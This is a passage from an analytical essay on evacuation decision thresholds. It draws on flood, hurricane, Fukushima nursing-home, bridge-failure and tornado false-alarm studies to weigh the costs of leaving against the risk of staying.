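An evacuation can save fewer lives as the flood approaches, so the threshold for ordering one rises. Officials might reject evacuation at a 10% chance of flooding because the threshold is 12%, then reject it again at 30% because only 1,000 people could still be saved, which puts the threshold at 33% or higher. Each decision would be correct according to the formula, but together they could be a serious mistake. The formula compares leaving now with never leaving, so it doesn't account for how the first refusal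 made the second more likely.

Kolen and van Gelder then used the method to judge Waterproef, the largest flood exercise ever held in the Netherlands. When officials had to decide whether to evacuate, the water authorities put the chance of flooding at 40–45%, well above the method's 9–12% threshold for evacuating. The officials knew that a flood would kill an estimated 10,000 people without an evacuation and 2,000 with one. They put off the full evacuation until the next day to see how the threat developed, partly because they feared losing credibility if no flood came.

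A threshold as high as 40% would be justified only if a life were worth between 0.4 and 1.9 million euros, depending on the property saved. Kolen and van Gelder suggest three possible explanations: saving lives may be a priority only on paper, 6.7 million euros may be too high a value for a life, or the officials may have delayed because they knew an evacuation would be hugely disruptive but had no figures for its cost. They doubt the first two.

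The value of a life implied by the officials' choice looks less strange when expressed in days. If the evacuation affects half the Dutch population, a day away costs about 100 euros per person, so the 6.7 million euros per life used in dike design gives a w of about 65,000. The officials' choice implies a w of roughly 4,000 to 18,000, a range that includes the figures for Vesuvius and Auckland. The inconsistency is within Dutch policy, because engineers designing a dike put a much higher value on a life than officials did when the water was rising.

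This threshold is also slightly unfair to the officials, because they had only postponed the evacuation. Suppose they would know for certain by the next day whether the flood was coming. Waiting would then have a 60% chance of avoiding a needless evacuation, saving about 3.7 billion euros on average. At 6.7 million euros per life, that saving justifies the delay only if waiting would lead to fewer than about 1,400 extra deaths in a flood, out of the 8,000 people whom an immediate evacuation would save. The limit would be lower with a less than perfect forecast. Kolen and van Gelder think the Netherlands can hardly complete an evacuation in the time available even with an early start, so losing a day would probably lead to more deaths than that. The officials probably did wait too long, but because time was short, not simply because the 40% chance of a flood exceeded the 12% threshold.

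### Injuries and lost trust

Hurricanes injure people as well as kill them, and false alarms may make the public trust the next warning less. Gulati and Sampson (2024), in *Comprehensive Economic Value of Skilled Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness*, set out to add injuries and other human factors to their earlier cost model for US military bases, which prepare in stages as the chance of destructive winds rises. Gulati, Sampson and colleagues (2026) published the full version in March 2026 as *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites*. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), it also includes evacuation costs and the long-term effects of forecast errors, such as lost public trust. A skilled forecast saves from about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases to over $70 million at larger ones, compared with a forecast that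 has no skill.

In the model, an injury costs $133,066 on average. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Woo used for Mount Ontake, about 75 injuries count as much as one death. If a hurricane injured ten people for each person it killed, counting the injuries would raise the total harm by 13% and lower the evacuation threshold by about 12%. Injuries therefore matter little to the decision unless they greatly outnumber deaths, as they may when people shelter in strong buildings.

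Lost trust could matter much more. Suppose that each false alarm does additional harm T. Leaving then costs C, plus T if the storm misses, and the threshold rises from C/L to

(C + T)/(L + T).

If the damage a false alarm does to trust (T) were as large as the burden of the evacuation itself, the threshold in the city with the 5% threshold would rise to about 9.5%. But a missed hurricane also damages trust. That damage should be counted in L, which lowers the threshold again. Holding officials responsible only for false alarms would bias them towards waiting.

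### A threshold that changes with time

*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to bridges. A warning closes the bridge and forces traffic to detour, while keeping it open risks a collapse. At each step, the paper's version of the Bellman equation compares the cost of closing now with the cost of staying open, including the chance of failure before the next decision.

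Solving the full equation would take too long, so Li and colleagues use a shortcut. A computer simulates many possible futures for the bridge, finds the single risk threshold with the lowest average cost, and applies it to today's decision. When new sensor readings arrive, it updates its estimate of the damage and finds a new threshold. Li and colleagues prove that updating the threshold this way never has a higher expected cost than keeping any one threshold throughout, provided that the models of damage and cost are correct and the averages are exact.

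The researchers tested the method on a Swedish lifting bridge where a steel member had cracked. Keeping the original threshold gave an expected cost of 3.31 million euros and a warning after at least 50 months. Updating the threshold reduced the expected cost to 1.287 million euros and brought the warning forward to the 24th month. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because at each step the researchers used the next five sets of real readings instead of predictions, and an operator would not have had those readings.

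The second test, on a cable-stayed bridge in China, used genuine predictions. The method called for a warning about one cable in the 53rd month, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year. The method gave no warning for an undamaged cable nearby. These results are encouraging, but two cables are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

The numbers from the bridge example don't carry over to hurricanes, because a closed bridge can reopen and a worn cable has no landfall date. But in both cases, the probability needed to justify acting changes over time. In the city above, a 10% chance of a strike was too low to justify leaving at 72 hours, because a better forecast was coming. At 48 hours, any probability above 6.25% justifies leaving, because there is no later chance to go.

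This complicates Marzocchi and Woo's proposal to agree on a threshold in calm times, but doesn't defeat it. A hurricane plan could set a separate threshold in advance for each forecast, based on the weight ratio, the time needed to clear the roads and how much forecasts usually improve from one to the next. Officials who waited at 10% could then cite a published rule, which would also commit them to ordering an evacuation a day later at a lower probability.

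## Fukushima 2011: when the evacuation itself kills

In the Dutch flood exercise, the evacuation was expected to kill 25 people and the flood thousands. At Fukushima, the evacuation was deadlier than the radiation people were fleeing. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-east Japan. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, and it told people 20 to 30 kilometres away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. Many frail people died after being moved, including some who would have received only tiny doses of radiation if they had stayed.

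### A threshold that stops above zero

Let m be the chance that moving kills an evacuee, whether or not the disaster comes. Leaving then costs bNd + amN, and the expected cost of staying is still p × aFN, so the threshold rises to

p* = (d/w + m)/F.

When m is zero, this is the old formula. As w grows, d/w approaches zero, but the threshold falls only as far as m/F. Someone who counts only deaths, not lost days, should therefore stay whenever p is below m/F, because moving would kill more people on average than the disaster would. In the simple model, that person would have followed the always-leave policy. If m is larger than F, people should stay even when the disaster is certain.

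The table gives thresholds for a week away from a disaster that would kill 20% of those who stay.

| Evacuees | m | Threshold at w = 10,000 | Threshold if only deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 0.004% | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| Care-home residents, careful move | 1% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Care-home residents, hurried move | 13% | 65% | 65% |

At w = 10,000, a week away counts as much as a 0.07% risk of death. Healthy adults face a much smaller risk on the road, so their threshold depends mainly on the days lost. The move is so dangerous for care-home residents that w hardly affects their threshold. The 13% comes from Fukushima and the 0.004% from Texas, but the 1% is an assumption.

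Before Hurricane Rita in September 2005, about 2.5 million people fled the Houston area, many spending hours in traffic and extreme heat. Roughly 100 died as a result, or one for every 25,000 people who left. Adding this risk raises the threshold from 5% to 5.4% in the coastal city used as the hurricane example, so the deaths were no reason for most people to stay. But 23 of the dead were nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas, and the journey was much more dangerous for them than the average suggests.

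### The official count

Fukushima Prefecture's *Damage caused by the earthquake and tsunami* lists 4,181 deaths up to November 2025. It classes 2,350 of them as disaster-related, meaning they resulted from indirect causes such as stress or declining health in evacuee housing. More people in the prefecture died from these indirect causes than directly from the earthquake and tsunami.

The tsunami also made people homeless, so not all of these deaths were due to the nuclear accident. Comparing Fukushima with the rest of the country gives a rough idea of the accident's share. Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026) puts the national totals at 15,901 direct deaths and 3,810 indirect ones. Outside Fukushima, there was about one indirect death for every ten direct ones. At that rate, Fukushima would have had about 190 indirect deaths, which leaves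 about 2,160 for the nuclear evacuation. Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* gives about 160,000 evacuees in May 2012, so m would be about 1.4%, or one evacuee in 74.

That figure is shaky. Local panels decide which deaths qualify, and Adnkronos' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports that the government has set no uniform criteria. Payments of up to 5 million yen encourage families to apply, but the large amount of medical paperwork discourages them. Panels in Fukushima may have approved claims more readily than panels elsewhere. Studies that compare death rates are better evidence, though they cover far fewer people.

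### Five nursing homes in Minamisoma

The city of Minamisoma had eight nursing homes, all in the zone where people could shelter or leave. All eight evacuated within two weeks because people feared radiation and supplies were running out. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues followed the residents of five homes, mostly until the end of 2011, and compared their death rate with the rate in the same homes over the previous five years (*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, 2013). The rate rose from 15 to 40 deaths per 100 person-years, or 2.7 times. Of the 328 people living in the five homes on the day of the earthquake, 75 died during the follow-up. At the old rate about 28 would have died, so the excess was about 14% of the residents.

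The death rate at least tripled in three of the homes and did not rise in one. Distance made no measurable difference. Three homes left without government help and arrived at places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on thin floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. Two homes travelled about 200 kilometres or a little more with government support, but the death rate still nearly quadrupled in one of them. It stayed level in the other, which was a rehabilitation centre with its own medical service, so its residents were probably better able to cope.

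All of these homes evacuated, so the study can't separate the effect of the evacuation from the shock of the earthquake. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than…*, compared 191 residents from three of the evacuated homes with 198 from two homes in the neighbouring city of Soma that did not evacuate, adjusting for age, sex and level of care needed.

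| Deaths per 1,000 residents per day | Before the earthquake | First 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated homes | 0.29 | 2.38 |
| Homes that stayed | 0.36 | 0.88 |

Deaths rose in both groups, but much more among the evacuees. Over 90 days, the difference between 2.38 and 0.88 amounts to about 13% of the residents, which is the value of m used above for a hurried move.

The 13% figure is probably too high for nursing homes in general. The three homes that Murakami and colleagues studied had the three largest increases in the earlier study. Nomura and colleagues also cite American research in which hurricane evacuations roughly doubled the death rate. If the rate in Minamisoma had doubled for three months, m would have been about 4%.

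The homes in Soma are also an imperfect guide to what would have happened if Minamisoma's residents had stayed. Minamisoma was more cut off, and homes there were running short of food, fuel and drugs. Residents left in a cold building without medicine might also have died in large numbers. The comparison is stronger evidence for sending staff and supplies to the homes than for keeping residents there without them.

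### What the evacuees avoided

Murakami and colleagues estimated that if the three homes had waited 90 days and then moved in an orderly way, residents would have received an extra 0.4 millisieverts (mSv), the unit for radiation dose, and staff about 0.6 mSv. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) uses a reference range of 20 to 100 mSv for emergencies. The researchers converted each dose into a lifetime risk of dying from a cancer it causes, which is F for a radiation release.

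| Dose | Woman aged 20 | Woman aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 more days in Minamisoma | 0.004% | 0.0002% |
| 20 mSv | 0.16% | 0.012% |
| 100 mSv | 0.86% | 0.065% |

An 80-year-old with m at 13% should stay even if a dose of 100 mSv is certain, because the move is 200 times as likely to kill her as the dose is. The residents lost about 11,000 days of life between them in the evacuation, of which the earthquake alone would account for about 880. Residents and staff together gained 27 days from the radiation they avoided, with fewer than two of those days going to the residents.

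For a 20-year-old care worker, with w at 17,000, avoiding an otherwise certain dose of 100 mSv is worth about 145 days away. On radiation risk alone, young staff might therefore have good reason to leave a building where the residents should stay. But the residents depend on the staff to survive, and the change of carers was probably one cause of the deaths. Asking older carers to stay would ease this conflict, because a 60-year-old woman's risk from the same dose is about a quarter of a 20-year-old's.

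Nobody knew these doses in March 2011, and the reactors might have released much more radiation. Murakami and colleagues do not blame the homes for leaving. But by the formula, with m at 13%, moving the residents was justified only if staying carried more than a 13% risk of death, and no dose in the ICRP's range carries a risk close to that.

### The journey and the years away

A hurried move and a long exile can both kill, and they call for different remedies. Write m₀ for the risk of the move itself and m₁ for the added risk on each day away. The threshold becomes

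p* = (m₀ + d × (m₁ + 1/w))/F.

In the nursing homes, m₀ seems to have been by far the larger part. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, though this may be partly because the weakest residents did not survive it. The death rate was very high for about 90 days, then fell, but not to its earlier level.

For the wider population, the years away probably mattered more. Murakami and colleagues cite worsening weight, blood sugar and cholesterol among people in temporary housing. The official death count had passed 1,700 by the time they wrote. Fukushima Prefecture's *Damage caused by the 2011- earthquake and tsunami* shows 2,268 in March 2019, only 82 fewer than in 2025, so most of the deaths came in the early years. The later figures may be too low, though, because it is hard to prove that the evacuation caused a death eight years later.

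Better ambulances and a bed at the destination reduce m₀. Only good housing, medical care or an earlier return can reduce the harm from m₁. The harm from the first move is already done when people decide whether to return, so, like the days already lost on Guadeloupe, it should not affect that decision. But going home is another move with its own risk, so a frail person who has settled in a new home may do best to stay there even after the old one is safe.

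People also have more time to leave contaminated ground than to escape a mudflow. The radiation dose builds up slowly, so once the danger of a large new release has passed, a care home can often wait to evacuate until it has a proper plan.

### The J-value

Whether long-term relocation was worthwhile is a separate question. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) tried to answer it for Chernobyl and Fukushima in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*. The J-value (J for judgement) is the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on it. Spending is justified if J is 1 or less, and a J of 2 means the measure cost twice the reasonable maximum.

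Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, explain that the reasonable maximum comes from a life-quality index, which rises with both income and life expectancy. In its simplest form the index is

Q = X × G^(1−ε),

where X is the years a person can expect to live, G is yearly income and ε measures how quickly extra income loses its appeal. A small gain in life, δX, raises Q by the fraction δX/X. Giving up δG of income each year lowers it by (1−ε) × δG/G. The two balance when the total given up over X years is G × δX/(1−ε). If ε were 0.85, one extra year of life would justify spending 6.7 years' income.

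| People moved | Number | Share for whom relocation was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 115,000 | 26–62% |
| Chernobyl, after 1990 | 220,000 | None |
| Fukushima | 160,000 | None |

PolicyBristol's *Calculating the value of human life* (2018) gives the figures behind some of these verdicts. About 31,000 people near Chernobyl would have lost more than nine months of life by staying, so moving them was justified. The other 85,000 people moved in 1986 would have lost three months on average by staying. Residents of Tomioka, the Fukushima town with the highest dose (51 mSv in the first year), gained just under three months of life by staying away for six years.

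Philip Thomas told The Japan Times, in *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money study says* (2016), that the study's verdict relied on hindsight and that the team did not blame the authorities. The verdict also concerns long-term relocation, so it does not show that leaving for the first days or weeks was wrong.

Critics object to the method more than to the result. Spackman's *Review of the J-value literature*, written for the British safety regulator, concluded that the method relies on strong assumptions about what people want and is less robust than the usual ways of valuing a statistical life. Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017) argue in *Valuing safety* that looking only at remaining life expectancy is too narrow. They imagine a 40-year-old who can halve the risk of death either this year or at 80. Halving the later risk adds about six times as much life expectancy, but many people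 would surely rather be safer now.

Thomas and Waddington reply that the later reduction is 40 times as large and would cost far more to achieve. That is a fair point about costs, but it doesn't show that people value a gain in life expectancy equally no matter when the danger comes. Their claim that data have validated the J-value isn't very convincing either. The main evidence is that life expectancy rises with income across countries roughly as the model predicts, but there are many other reasons why people in richer countries live longer.

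Most of this doesn't change the verdict on Fukushima. Cancers from radiation mostly appear decades later, so relocation looks even worse if people care less about distant risks. It would look better if people had a special dread of cancer. Relocation looks bad even without the J-value, because people in Tomioka gave up about 24 days at home for each day of life they gained. If a death is taken as the loss of 40 years, that implies a w of about 355,000, more than five times the highest weight in the Auckland comparison. Oka found that most of Japan's measures against the radiation cost more than 100 million yen, roughly a million dollars, per life-year saved.

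### Staying indoors

Frail people who don't move usually shelter in place, which means staying inside with the windows shut until the danger passes. If sheltering reduces the fraction killed from F to Fₛ, moving is better only when p is above (d/w + m)/Fₛ, so halving F doubles the threshold. In the table of care-home moves, the threshold for a hurried move would rise from 65% to 131%, which p can never reach, so those residents should never leave. Healthy adults would still leave at 0.74%.

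Sheltering works only with staff, food and heating. In Minamisoma the instruction to stay indoors lasted until 22 April, far longer than homes could manage without deliveries. Two of the five homes that Nomura and colleagues studied had neither heating nor a reliable supply of meals before they evacuated.

Guidance has since moved towards shorter and more selective evacuations. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, founded in 2012, now plans for most people between 5 and 30 kilometres from a damaged plant to shelter first and leave if radiation readings require it. If moving patients would endanger them, they can wait in specially protected buildings until transport and a bed are ready. The campaign group WePlanet reports that the ICRP came to favour limiting evacuations to about a week. Since 2017, US federal rules have required nursing homes that receive public insurance money to plan for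 sheltering as well as evacuation. Having a plan may not help much, though. In 2006, 54 of the 59 municipalities in Fukushima prefecture reported having evacuation strategies for elderly people.

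## Tornado warnings and flood orders: whether people still leave after false alarms

The calculations so far assume that people leave when officials tell them to. If only some people obey, the threshold for a single order stays the same. But a false alarm may make people less willing to obey the next order, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The next order would then save fewer lives, and officials should count that loss when deciding whether to give the first one.

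### How a false alarm raises the threshold

In the coastal city with the 5% threshold, leaving loses 5 person-days per resident and staying through a direct hit loses 100. Suppose a second storm threatens the city later in the season, with a 40% chance of a strike. If everybody obeys the second order, it saves an average of 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 person-days per resident.

Now suppose that everybody obeys the first order but that only 80% obey the second if the first was a false alarm. The second order then saves 28 person-days per resident instead of 35. The false alarm has therefore done additional harm of 7 person-days, which is the T in the hurricane formula for lost trust. The threshold for the first order becomes

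(C + T)/(L + T) = (5 + 7)/(100 + 7) = 11.2%.

| Fall in obedience after a false alarm | T (person-days per resident) | Threshold for the first order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 5 points | 1.75 | 6.6% |
| 10 points | 3.5 | 8.2% |
| 20 points | 7 | 11.2% |
| 50 points | 17.5 | 19.1% |

The second order's threshold is still 5%, because no later order depends on it. If failing to order an evacuation before a hurricane damaged trust as much as a false alarm does, the 11.2% would fall only to 10.5%.

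The harm grows if people remember false alarms for longer. *A model evaluating effect of disaster warning issuance conditions* (Uchida, 2012) simulated landslide warnings in which each false alarm multiplies a resident's chance of leaving by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.8, three false alarms in a row, about the number Regnier found for each correct hurricane evacuation, would cut that chance to 51% of its original level. If the coastal city expected three more storms like the second one, and trust never recovered, the threshold for the first order would be about 20%. Today's decision changes later losses, as it does in alarm theory when there are switching costs.

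Officials can respond by warning less often. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed the cost-loss model so that the share of users who heed a forecaster depends on the trigger, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. A lower trigger causes more false alarms, so fewer users act on the warnings. The best trigger may therefore be higher than it would be if users always obeyed.

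In the village with the siren, at w = 10,000, the original siren saves 15,251 person-days a week compared with never leaving, if everybody obeys it. A stricter siren that sounds before only 60% of disasters and in just 2% of quiet weeks would save 11,819 with full obedience. But if 60% of villagers obey the original and 90% obey the stricter one, the original saves about 9,150 and the stricter one saves about 10,640, even though the stricter one misses twice as many disasters.

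### The cry-wolf game

People may also ignore an order because they suspect officials would give it regardless of the evidence. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game between an authority and an evacuee.

1. A threat is either real or not. Both players know its probability, the base rate.
2. The authority receives a signal, either "threat" or "all clear", which is correct with a known probability. The evacuee doesn't see it.
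3. The authority orders an evacuation or does nothing. Without an order, the evacuee stays.
4. After an order, the evacuee works out how likely the threat now is and decides whether to leave.

Leaving costs the evacuee C_E. Staying costs L_E if the threat is real and nothing otherwise. Someone who leaves still suffers the harm from a real threat with probability q. The authority puts its own values, C_A and L_A, on the same losses and pays k for each order. The evacuee leaves if the risk after an order is above

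C_E/((1 − q)L_E).

If a share s of people obey, the authority gives the order when the risk after its signal is above

(C_A + k/s)/((1 − q)L_A).

Low obedience therefore makes the authority more reluctant, since it pays for the order but moves fewer people.

In the best outcome, the authority orders an evacuation only after a threat signal and the evacuee always obeys. The cry-wolf outcome occurs when the authority wants people out even after an all-clear, but the evacuee will leave only if an order is good evidence of a threat. In that case, the authority always orders an evacuation after a threat signal and sometimes after an all-clear, and the evacuee obeys only some of the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If leaving is so burdensome that even a threat signal wouldn't justify it, the evacuee never obeys and the authority gives no orders.

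Rigos and colleagues illustrate the game with a base rate of 0.05%, a loss of $1.5 million for both players, q at 1%, C_A at $100, k at $20 and C_E at $200. They report a cry-wolf outcome when the signal is 80% accurate, which seems to be a mistake. The evacuee's threshold would be about 0.013%, so the base rate alone would justify leaving, and the evacuee would obey every order. Setting C_E at $1,000 instead raises the threshold to 0.067%, above the base rate, and produces the cry-wolf outcome.

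| Accuracy of the signal | Orders after a threat signal | Orders after an all-clear | Obedience | Real threats that people escape by leaving in time or suffer despite leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always | 60% of the time | 23% | 21% |
| 90% | Always | Never | 100% | 90% |

With the less accurate signal, people would be out of the building in 80% of real threats if the authority could commit to ordering evacuations only after a threat signal. It can't, because the risk after an all-clear is 0.0125%, above its threshold of 0.008%. The evacuee knows the authority would order an evacuation even after an all-clear, so the authority's extra caution leaves people in place during most real threats.

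Better detection solves the problem because the authority can then trust an all-clear. Raising the cost of an order from $20 to about $86 per person would also work, though Rigos and colleagues call this wasteful. A public inquiry after each false alarm might have a similar effect. Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills in advance so that people don't mistake them for real orders.

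The game has only one round, so its players can't learn from past false alarms. It explains why an evacuee might distrust an overcautious authority, but not how quickly trust declines or recovers.

### The Warning Compliance Model

Wiens and colleagues (2020) made trust an explicit part of the decision in their Warning Compliance Model, which Mahdavian (2020), in *Emergency Decision Making and Disaster Recovery*, includes as one of five studies. A local government can advise people to leave a flood zone but can't force them. Everyone sees the flood warning and knows how accurate such warnings are. The government knows more about how badly a flood would affect residents, who combine its advice with their own estimate:

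expected impact = trust × advice + (1 − trust) × own estimate.

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and advice is 1 if the government tells people to leave and 0 if it tells them they can stay. Leaving is worthwhile if the probability of a flood, multiplied by the expected impact and the loss from being caught, is above the cost of leaving. The model puts that loss at 5 million euros and the cost of leaving at 2,660 euros: 160 for the move and 2,500 for the disruption. Leaving out traffic and the cost of going home again, a resident whose own estimate is 0.5 has these thresholds:

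| Trust | Threshold if told to leave | Threshold if told to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.53% |
| 1 | 0.05% | Never leaves |

The government's advice changes the resident's decision only when the flood probability is between the two thresholds. This range, called the zone of compliance in the model, widens as trust in the government increases. Trust also makes it dangerous to withhold an order, because people who rely on the government may assume they are safe without one. Wiens and colleagues therefore advise officials to give the order even when they expect people to leave anyway.

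Even people who fully trust a warning may stay if the risk it signals is too low. In the model's coastal city, the highest level of warning raises the chance of an extreme flood more than a hundredfold, from 0.00055% a day to about 0.07%. Residents further inland still stay because, once traffic is included, they would leave only if the chance reached 0.11%, even with full trust. They would ignore a government that cared only about saving lives and therefore told them to leave.

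Fewer false alarms or less disruptive evacuations could change that. The highest warning comes on 0.45% of quiet days. If it came on a tenth as many, it would imply a flood risk above 0.7%. Halving the burden of leaving would lower the risk at which evacuation is worthwhile to about 0.055%, so residents with enough trust in the warning would go. Trust in officials' road preparations also matters, because people who doubt them expect to get stuck and find leaving less attractive.

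The model assumes that trust stays the same, whatever happened after earlier warnings. Wiens and colleagues judge from previous research that false alarms have a fairly modest effect, leading people to turn to other sources of information without destroying the government's credibility. The tornado studies provide a check on that judgement.

### False alarms and tornado deaths

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect is large anywhere, it should be visible there. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other influences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and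 expected injuries 14–32% higher.

The best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths doesn't record what people did after a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People were less likely to act in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. If people were otherwise equally likely to shelter or do nothing, 39% lower odds would mean that sheltering fell from 50% to 38%.

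It is hard to see, though, how people could lose faith because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Nearly two thirds of those surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, and respondents' ratings did not predict whether they acted. The 804 interviews are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same county and so had the same false-alarm share. Some of the 17 events were themselves false alarms, when people would have seen less reason to shelter.

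In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average county false-alarm share was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if false alarms became much rarer.

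Where false alarms are common, sheltering less may also be a sensible response to weaker warnings. Suppose that a tornado passes over one in 500 homes in a warned area and kills one in 100 of the people there who have not sheltered. If a quarter of warnings are correct, half an hour in a shelter is worthwhile at any w above about 4,200. If only a tenth are correct, w has to be above about 10,400. Someone with w at 9,000 should therefore shelter in the first area but not in the second, even if they trust forecasters equally in both. More people will die in the second area when a tornado does come, but warning them against complacency would not address their reason for not sheltering.

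Most hurricane surveys have not found the effect that Simmons and Sutter reported. Dow and Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, and Trainor and colleagues cite their survey among several studies that found no significant effect of false alarms on later decisions. Flood research has found similar results. A survey can miss a small effect, and by the calculation above, a fall of only five points in obedience would raise the coastal city's threshold from 5% to 6.6%. Still, these surveys are hard to reconcile with a collapse in obedience after one or two false alarms.

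People may also forgive false alarms more easily for hurricanes, because they can watch the storm turn away on television, whereas a tornado warning may end with no visible sign of a tornado. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official statistics misrepresent how many warnings are false. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, but a family that sees the damage in the next town may trust later warnings more.

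### Joplin, 2011

On 22 May 2011 an EF5 tornado, the most violent class, struck Joplin, Missouri, and killed about 160 people. The sirens had first sounded more than 20 minutes before it reached the city. The National Weather Service later interviewed survivors and found that most had looked outside, turned on the television or waited for another sign of danger instead of going to shelter at the first siren. Many were used to hearing sirens without a tornado following, partly because Joplin also sounded them for severe winds. Research by Paul and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms may have affected whether people responded.

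Joplin is the clearest case for the false-alarm effect, but people who look for confirmation are not simply ignoring the warning. Spending two minutes checking the radar on television is reasonable with 20 minutes left, for the same reason that a city may wait for the next hurricane forecast, but it can be fatal with only two minutes left. People in Joplin could not tell from the siren how much time they had, or whether it was sounding for wind or a tornado.

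The death toll can't show how many people died because of the delay. Some might have died even if they had taken shelter sooner, because an EF5 tornado can destroy an ordinary house and few homes in Joplin had basements. There is also no otherwise identical city with fewer false alarms to compare with Joplin.

### Veslemannen, 2014–2019

Veslemannen was an unstable section of a mountain above a few homes in the Romsdalen valley in western Norway. Geologists began monitoring it continuously by radar in October 2014, when it seemed close to collapse. The authorities repeatedly evacuated the residents, usually when autumn rain made the rock move faster, and let them return when it didn't fall. They had ordered 16 evacuations by the time about 54,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 5 September 2019. The danger zone was empty, and nobody was hurt.

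If each false alarm had cut obedience by a fifth, as in the example based on Uchida's model, only about 3.5% of the residents would have left the sixteenth time. The case therefore shows that an evacuation order can still work after repeated false alarms. It is weaker evidence about trust, because Norwegian police can enforce an evacuation and only a few households were involved. Officials can check on a handful of homes, but not on every home in Houston or Naples.

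The residents also had good reasons to take each order seriously. Radar showed the rock speeding up, the geologists published the hazard level, and people in the valley could hear and see stones falling. Each evacuation followed a real change in the danger, even when no collapse happened.

Carnation, a town in Washington State below a large dam, had eight false dam alarms in four years, according to Nautilus. The first began when a crew working on the warning system set off the siren by accident. It sounded for over 40 minutes, and residents suffered lasting stress and anxiety. The alarms carried no information about the dam, so residents learned only that the siren could be wrong. Their distress should also be counted among the harms of a false alarm, whether or not they obey the next one.

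### Telling people the odds

In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies to explain false alarms afterwards. People who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning, though repeated false alarms are harder to excuse. Veslemannen fits this advice fairly well.

Telling people the probability of a hazard may do more to make them follow warnings than slightly reducing false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports on an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, in which participants repeatedly chose whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Some received only a forecast temperature and a recommendation, while others also saw the probability of freezing. The researchers also varied the rate of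 false alarms. Slightly lowering that rate made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice, but those who saw the probability followed it more often and made better decisions. The participants were risking a game budget in a laboratory, so the result may not fully apply to families deciding whether to leave home.

Earlier studies cited by Bolton and Katok (2018) in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* found that people made better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, but not as good as the information allowed. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes one reason for the shortfall. The villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy was wrong, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. Even 20 such warnings in a row without a wolf would be weak evidence that he was wrong, since that would happen 36%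 of the time if his 5% estimate were correct.

The alternative is to issue fewer warnings, which American forecasters have tried. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised the threshold for tornado warnings, which reduced false alarms but caused more missed tornadoes and left people less time to shelter. Simmons saw merit in the change. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

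If the trade makes little difference to deaths, the choice may depend on the time saved. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when warnings covered whole counties. That is 9.75 million person-days a year, equal to about 1,080 deaths at w = 9,000 if everybody had sheltered the whole time. Many people did not shelter, so the true loss was smaller. Warning a smaller area would still save time without requiring forecasters to miss more tornadoes.

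Publishing the odds will also lead some people who would leave only at a high risk to stay when they would have obeyed an order given without odds, and they may be right to stay. Officials should worry more about people who would want to leave if they believed the warning. In the coastal city, if explaining the odds cut the drop in obedience after a false alarm from 20 percentage points to 10, the risk needed to justify the first order would fall from 11.2% to 8.2%.

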